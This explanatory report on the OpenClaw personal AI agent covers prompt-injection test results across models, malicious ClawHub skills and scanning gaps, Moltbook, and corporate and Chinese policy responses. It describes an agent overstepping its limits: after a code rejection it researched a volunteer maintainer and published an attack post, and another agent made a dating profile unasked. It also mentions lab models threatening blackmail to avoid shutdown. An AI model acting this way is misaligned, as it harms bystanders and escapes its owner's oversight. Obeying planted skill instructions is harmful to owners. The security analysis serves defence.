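| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the machine | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
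| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group chat results seriously undermine the idea that a good model is enough. The attackers mentioned the agent in a shared group and asked for what they wanted, and every model complied every time. Zhao and colleagues traced this partly to OpenClaw itself, which gave group members' messages the same label as the owner's requests when it passed them to the model. Results from tools, such as fetched emails, had a different label. The attack worked even from an account that had never paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately, so the pairing codes that protect private chats did not help. Steinberger's advice to sandbox shared agents would protect the owner's files from this attack, but not the email account.

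Outside group chats, his claim about strong models looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 3 of the other 154 cases, or about 2%. But being good at coding evidently doesn't make a model hard to fool. GPT-5.3-Codex, a leading coding model at the time, failed on 10 of the 50 emails, while Kimi K2.5 failed on 3. These models date from early 2026. Each case also seems to have been run once, so small differences mean little.

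Zhao and colleagues then added two defences. A filter looked for suspicious instructions before the model read the text, and a set of fixed rules allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack got through. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls. However, the researchers had written seven of the rules to suit the resources in their test, and tried the defences with only one model. They say the result is not a general safety claim.

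*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between models. The study tested OpenClaw with six models on 47 hostile scenarios. Without extra protection, DeepSeek V3.2 blocked 17% and Claude Opus 4.6 83%. Many scenarios gave the agent a harmful command directly, so these figures measure more than prompt injection. In one test of planted text, the agent had to summarise a file containing an instruction to send private settings to an outsider. Claude and Qwen3 Max refused to follow the instruction, GPT-5.3-Codex was inconsistent, and the other three obeyed it.

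Adding a layer that held risky actions for human approval raised the range to between 19.1% and 91.5%. It helped GPT-5.3-Codex most, adding 17 percentage points, and barely helped the weakest models. The layer checked each tool call separately, so it could miss an attack split into innocent-looking steps. Shan and colleagues left tests with real people approving the actions to future work. Even worried experts admit to approving most of an agent's requests, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

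Prompt injection has already caused trouble outside the laboratory. In January 2026 an attacker put an instruction in the title of a public bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. An automated Claude session that sorted these reports followed the instruction. Krebs on Security reports that the attacker then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

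### When the instructions come as a skill

The Cline incident was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something people install because they trust the source. OpenClaw has its own supply chain in the skills its users install. An attacker who plants instructions in an email still has to get the model to follow them, whereas owners install skills for the model to follow.

An instruction in a skill's text file to fetch something from a website and run it has much the same effect as code if the agent has access to the command line. The text can also trick users into running harmful commands themselves. Many honest skills begin with setup steps, so users are used to pasting commands they don't understand.

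*From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the Google-owned malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill that contained almost no code and that no antivirus program flagged. Its instructions told users to first install an extra component, which was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

Jamieson O'Reilly had already shown how easily someone could get a malicious skill onto ClawHub and make it popular. In January he uploaded a skill with a deliberately harmless backdoor and used a simple flaw to inflate its download count. It rose to the top of the chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack. HackerNoobTips, a less reliable source, reports that 16 developers downloaded it within eight hours and that it did nothing except contact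 O'Reilly's server to prove it had run.

HackerNoobTips also identifies the skill as "What Would Elon Do?", which Cisco's Chang, Narajala and Habler examined with their new scanner. According to a summary in AllMind's *Personal AI Agents like Moltbot Are a Security Nightmare*, the scanner produced nine findings, two of them critical, including a hidden command that sent data to an outside server. If the identification is right, Cisco's result and O'Reilly's experiment are the same case, not two separate attacks. The scanner still worked as intended, since nobody can tell from a skill's instructions whether the person receiving the data means well.

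The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube downloaders and automatic updaters, or used misspellings of ClawHub's name. The other six included a supposed weather tool that stole the agent's stored credentials. Koi's report is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, but the agent's owner, the researcher Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

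Other companies published different totals around the same time. VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 skills by 2 February and found hundreds of malicious ones, 314 of them from one publisher. OpenSourceMalware counted 386. By 16 February Koi's count had risen to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. The Chinese security company Antiy later counted 1,184, according to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*.

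These totals overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many skills more than once. They also count skills rather than victims. The best available indication of reach is Snyk's report of 7,743 downloads for one malicious skill called "clawhub", which ClawHub removed on 3 February. But O'Reilly had just shown that download counts could be faked, and a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the malware.

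Many more skills are carelessly written than malicious. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability. That figure includes sloppy code as well as malicious code, so it is not comparable with Koi's 12%.

### Scanning and what it misses

VirusTotal offered to help in its post, and OpenClaw announced a partnership within days. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub.

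According to OpenClaw, the system first computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If it finds no earlier analysis, it uploads the whole skill, and a language model from Google's Gemini family describes what the instructions and code would actually do. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily.

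Steinberger told Fridman that the scanning was "not gonna be perfect", and the announcement he signed with O'Reilly and VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero calls it "not a silver bullet". The announcement warns that a skill could use ordinary language to direct an agent to do harm without matching any known malware. The Gemini analysis should catch some of these skills, but Gemini is also a language model, so the attacker's text may trick it too.

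Scanning also causes trouble for honest authors. In roughly the month to 30 April, the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues, and according to OpenClaw about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious. Moderators therefore spent much of their time undoing the scanner's mistakes, and users who see many false warnings tend to stop reading them. The figures don't show what share of all warnings were wrong, because the total number of warnings is unknown and wrongly flagged authors have the most reason to appeal.

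Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that still got through between February and May and found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Two were Mac password stealers that used the same false setup step as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's checks had passed one of them. A third skill contained a file so large that scanners skipped it. The security company JFrog had publicly described that skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May.

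The last two skills contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a scheme to push up the price of a token. A virus scanner has little to detect in either skill, because the harm comes from advice and trades that serve the publisher instead of the agent's owner.

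The financial adviser also fetched its list of products from the publisher's server each time it ran. The publisher could therefore change the recommendations after ClawHub had approved the skill, without changing the files checked in the daily scans. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

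Five is a small number for a directory of that size, although Unit 42 doesn't claim to have found everything. It advises organisations to read a skill's files line by line and watch which outside servers it contacts. A company with a security team can do that, but someone who installed the agent to answer family texts almost certainly won't. The safer choice for that person is to install very few skills and keep the agent away from accounts that hold money.

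## User ownership, responsibility and the move to OpenAI

Steinberger accepts a good deal of risk in OpenClaw because he would rather have users hold the access a personal agent needs than give it to a company that runs the agent for them.

### The case for owning the agent

Steinberger begins his argument with hosted assistants, which run on a company's servers. They read a user's mail through a connector, a standing permission to access the user's Gmail account, which gives the company broad access to personal data. In his spring talk, he contrasted this with an agent on the user's own machine, which can keep its files there and send a model only the information a task requires.

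A local agent also lets its owner change models. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steinberger described a non-technical friend who was paying Anthropic 200 euros a month to run OpenClaw. Anthropic blocked him because its rules didn't allow that use of a subscription. The friend was devastated, but he switched to a $10-a-month model from MiniMax and carried on. If Anthropic had hosted the agent as well as the model, he would probably have lost both.

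Steinberger's last premise is that a user's own agent can use whatever services the user can. A startup that wants to read its customers' Gmail needs Google's approval, which he says can take half a year, while a personal agent needs only its owner's login. If a service has no API (an interface for programs), the agent can open the website in a browser and click through it, including the "I'm not a robot" box. Steinberger therefore considers every app "a very slow API".

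This last premise is the weakest, because a service may let a person do something by hand and still forbid a program to do it. Even Steinberger doesn't believe that the owner's permission is always enough. He wrote Bird, a command-line tool that used Twitter's internal interface, which he admits was "not very allowed". When Twitter asked him to take it down, he called the request totally fair. He also blocks anyone who replies to him on Twitter with AI-written text, and thinks platforms should clearly mark what agents post.

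Running the agent at home doesn't keep all the data at home. If the agent answers an email using a hosted model, the text of that email goes to the model's provider, along with any memory files the gateway has loaded. Steinberger accepts this for limited amounts of information. Sharing data this way is still better than giving a company the whole mailbox, but how much better depends on what the agent reads. An agent that checks the inbox every half hour may eventually send the provider nearly everything. Running the model at home avoids this, though small models are easier to fool.

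Fridman raised the other main objection, that people who control their own data also have to protect it. A hosting company has staff to install updates and watch for break-ins. Someone running OpenClaw at home has to do this alone, and the February scan of exposed gateways showed that many people don't. Local control is worth having if the owner can exercise it, but an open gateway may give that control to whoever finds it.

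### Advice that beginners ignored

Steinberger knew that many of his users couldn't do this. As OpenClaw spread, people came into its Discord channel asking what a terminal was. He thought anyone who had to ask shouldn't use it yet, and suggested that people with no idea of the risks wait until he had worked more of them out. "They would not listen to the creator," he told Fridman. They installed it anyway, and he concluded that he could no longer stop it from spreading.

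One of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned that the project was far too dangerous for people who couldn't understand how to run a command line. Casey Newton, who tried the agent and gave up on it, wrote in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* that it was unsafe without serious technical expertise and oversight.

Steinberger didn't strictly follow his own advice. He had set up OpenClaw for the friend whom Anthropic later blocked, and was delighted when the friend got hooked. He also told Fridman that he would work on security first and simplify installation only when he could recommend the program to his mother. Version 2.0 seems inconsistent with that plan, because it simplified installation but left the sandbox off.

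Telling beginners to wait makes sense if the risk falls on the person who installs the agent. Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director, bore that risk herself. She chose to run the agent, and it deleted her own email.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh made no such choice. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library, and he rejected it. Willison (2026) noticed that the agent's GitHub profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, which suggested that it ran on OpenClaw. Its operator later confirmed this.

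In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human who understands the changes to vouch for any new code. In a follow-up, he adds that he had found this improvement himself and reserved it for beginners, though writing up the task took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding.

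The agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words. In the post, it called him prejudiced and insecure, claimed he was protecting a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept proposing code to other projects.

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. His count is informal, but it makes sense that people who read only the agent's version would tend to believe it. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that it later admitted an AI tool had made up.

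The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement, which describes a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator had told the agent, mostly in messages of five to ten words, to find projects, fix bugs, answer comments and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up.

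The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down if it was right and not to be an asshole. The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, so the agent may have written them itself.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the account's GitHub record. He found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that stretch. This makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but the operator could still have sent a one-line order. The operator is also anonymous and has good reason to play down their part.

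The operator had been fairly careful by the standards of OpenClaw's security advice. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data. This setup did not protect Shambaugh, because publishing blog posts was part of the agent's job.

The case also shows the drawback of being able to change models freely. The operator switched between several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The same freedom meant that Anthropic couldn't take away the agent belonging to Steinberger's friend, but it left Shambaugh with no company he could ask to stop the attack. Shambaugh wants rules that would identify AI agents, make their operators liable and let others trace who owns them. Steinberger's idea of labeling what agents post would do only the first of these, since a label doesn't reveal the owner.

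A computer science student found that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible partners without his explicit direction. The news agency AFP found another MoltMatch profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent.

### Moltbook

Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where AI agents would post and humans could only read. He had named his own OpenClaw agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Engadget's *Meta is buying Moltbook, the ridiculous social network populated by AI bots*, he simply asked the agent to create a social network.

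Screenshots of agents debating consciousness and scheming against humans soon spread. But people could easily pose as agents. According to Wikipedia's *Moltbook*, the site at first had no way to check who was posting, although in February it added a test meant to keep humans out. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated 54% of the activity came from humans posing as bots. He cautions that it's unclear whether these people told their agents what to post or posted by hand.

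The share may well have been higher among the posts that became famous, because a frightening screenshot was a good way to get attention. Fridman believes humans prompted most of them.

The site was also badly secured. On 1 February 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* adds that researchers traced one dramatic post to a person who had used this flaw to write under an agent's name.

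Steinberger called Moltbook art and "the finest slop". He stayed up an extra hour to read it. He thought the posts were so varied because OpenClaw encourages owners to give their agents different personalities. He also suspected many owners had told their agents to write about the end of the world as a joke. He wasn't worried about the security problems, since the worst he could imagine was somebody else posting slop from an owner's agent account.

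Fridman replied that the site could also leak API keys, which let their holder use paid services at the owner's expense. Steinberger half agreed, then moved on to a supposed leak of a social security number, which he said was a prompted stunt with a fake number. That was a reasonable answer about the number, but it didn't address the keys. He also overlooked that the site's readers were agents, some of them with access to their owners' email. Anyone who took over a popular account could use it to send those agents hidden instructions.

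Fridman also worried about the public's reaction. He said Moltbook may be funny to people who know how it works, but for everyone else it is a powerful way to spread fear. Steinberger partly agreed. People had written to him in capital letters, begging him to shut the site down, and others insisted that something was true because their agent had told them so. He thought it was good that this had happened in 2026 rather than 2030, when AI might be capable enough to be truly frightening.

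On 10 March, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr (Fortune, 2026). Existing users could keep using the site for the time being. In a statement quoted by Engadget, Meta praised the site's always-on directory for connecting agents. That directory would be useful even if people, rather than agents, had written all of the site's famous posts.

### What the cases mean for AI safety

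Shambaugh connects his case to earlier safety tests at Anthropic, in which models threatened to reveal an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. Shambaugh considers his experience the first known case of such behaviour outside a laboratory. The comparison is useful but goes a little too far, because the agent didn't blackmail him with a secret. Its behaviour was still worrying, because it put public pressure on a person who stood in the way of its task.

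Rathbun's file contained only plain English, without the jailbreak usually needed to make a model misbehave (a prompt designed to defeat its safety training). A commentator Shambaugh quotes called it "a very tame configuration". If a few boastful lines were enough, testing models only against obviously malicious prompts will miss some of the danger. An agent that can rewrite its own personality file is even harder to test, because it may behave differently a week later.

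Moltbook, including the screenshots of agents plotting there, is much poorer evidence of how agents behave unprompted, because researchers cannot yet separate human posts from the rest. The matplotlib entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is also worded cautiously. It includes Shambaugh's account but says only that the agent "allegedly" published the post.

### Warnings, bans and the response in China

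Some companies warned against OpenClaw while finding uses for it. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened it to a virus. By May, Microsoft was internally testing ClawPilot, its own desktop software based on OpenClaw. Cisco described personal agents of this kind as a security nightmare. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security began her guide to running OpenClaw safely with "Don't use it". She argued that removing everything dangerous from OpenClaw leaves you with the equivalent of ChatGPT, but with more work to set up.

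China's response was similarly divided. In March the authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers, because they were worried about leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and heavy energy use. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it. Chinese developers adapted the agent to the country's own models and messaging apps, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, announced services based on OpenClaw. OpenClaw's blog reports that Tencent also assigned full-time maintainers to the project and gave it a direct line to Tencent's security team.

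These policies can be reconciled. A bank or government office holds other people's records, and those people haven't agreed to let an agent handle them. A programmer trying out OpenClaw on a spare computer mostly risks their own data. It is sensible to restrict use in such institutions while encouraging programmers to experiment, although Shambaugh's experience shows that an agent on a separate machine can still harm outsiders.

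### Why Steinberger joined OpenAI

When the Fridman interview came out on 12 February, Steinberger was still choosing between OpenAI and Meta. He could also have carried on alone or started a company, which investors were eager to fund. But he had already run a company and didn't want to do it again, and he foresaw a conflict of interest. If he sold a version for businesses and a volunteer contributed an audit log, a record of what the agent had done, he might be tempted to reserve that feature for paying customers.

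Steinberger was losing between $10,000 and $20,000 a month running OpenClaw on his own, partly because he passed its sponsorship money on to the developers of software it depended on.

Zuckerberg's approach was more personal than OpenAI's. He contacted Steinberger on WhatsApp, asked for ten minutes to finish some coding, and then argued with him for about ten minutes over whether Claude Code or Codex was better. Zuckerberg spent a week using OpenClaw and sent Steinberger praise and complaints. OpenAI showed less interest in using the agent but tempted Steinberger with unreleased technology and very fast computing, and he had agreed to keep the details secret. Steinberger already loved Codex and called himself its biggest unpaid advertiser.

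On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Gizmodo (2026) quotes his promise that OpenClaw would become a foundation, "open, independent, and just getting started". He said that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, which would require access to the newest models and more work on safety. He told Fridman that he wasn't doing it for the money, and that he had never worked at a large company and wanted to know what it was like.

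Steinberger has also criticised European regulation, and complained that Europeans met his work with calls for rules and responsibility while Americans were enthusiastic. The European response would understandably annoy someone giving away software at a loss. But Shambaugh, an American volunteer, was asking for much the same things in the same month, with good reason.

### The foundation, Claw Labs and Dots

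Steinberger expected people to say he had sold out. He had told both companies that OpenClaw must remain open source, perhaps under an arrangement like Google's Chrome browser, which is built on the open-source Chromium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would continue to support the project inside a foundation and that he expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to become central to OpenAI's products.

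In the spring, Steinberger said that the OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit, was almost set up, but that banking paperwork was still delaying it and it needed full-time staff. By the end of April, a Foundation employee was helping him with releases. AI Engineer's *OpenClaw* names Dave Morin as the Foundation's chairperson and notes that Steinberger still makes technical decisions.

Much of the support OpenClaw describes comes as work and services. NVIDIA and Tencent provide engineers, and Blacksmith supplies computers for testing. OpenAI provides access to its models, a tool that looks for security flaws, and "commitments" to help keep the project open and independent. Steinberger's post doesn't specify these commitments or give any sums, so outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenClaw would manage if OpenAI withdrew.

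Steinberger has recruited maintainers from several companies to try to prevent any one company from taking control of the project. The licence also helps, because it lets anyone unhappy with the project's direction copy the code and develop it separately, though they wouldn't get the maintainers or the famous name.

OpenAI could influence the project without giving orders. OpenClaw users who connect Codex already get its checks on individual actions, so the safest setup may increasingly be one that uses OpenAI's products. Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, also makes technical decisions for a project that is supposed to work equally well with competitors' models. That doesn't show that he has favoured his employer, but the foundation will need people who can overrule him if he does.

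At OpenAI he runs a team called Claw Labs, which he says works on "shared product improvements". In September 2026 OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots. Fortune reported in December that they had become available to subscribers paying $20 a month and could browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. This is close to the work Altman hired Steinberger to do, but it doesn't establish that Claw Labs built any part of Dots. If it did, Steinberger helped make the kind of product he used to contrast with OpenClaw, one that gives a company access to its users' accounts.
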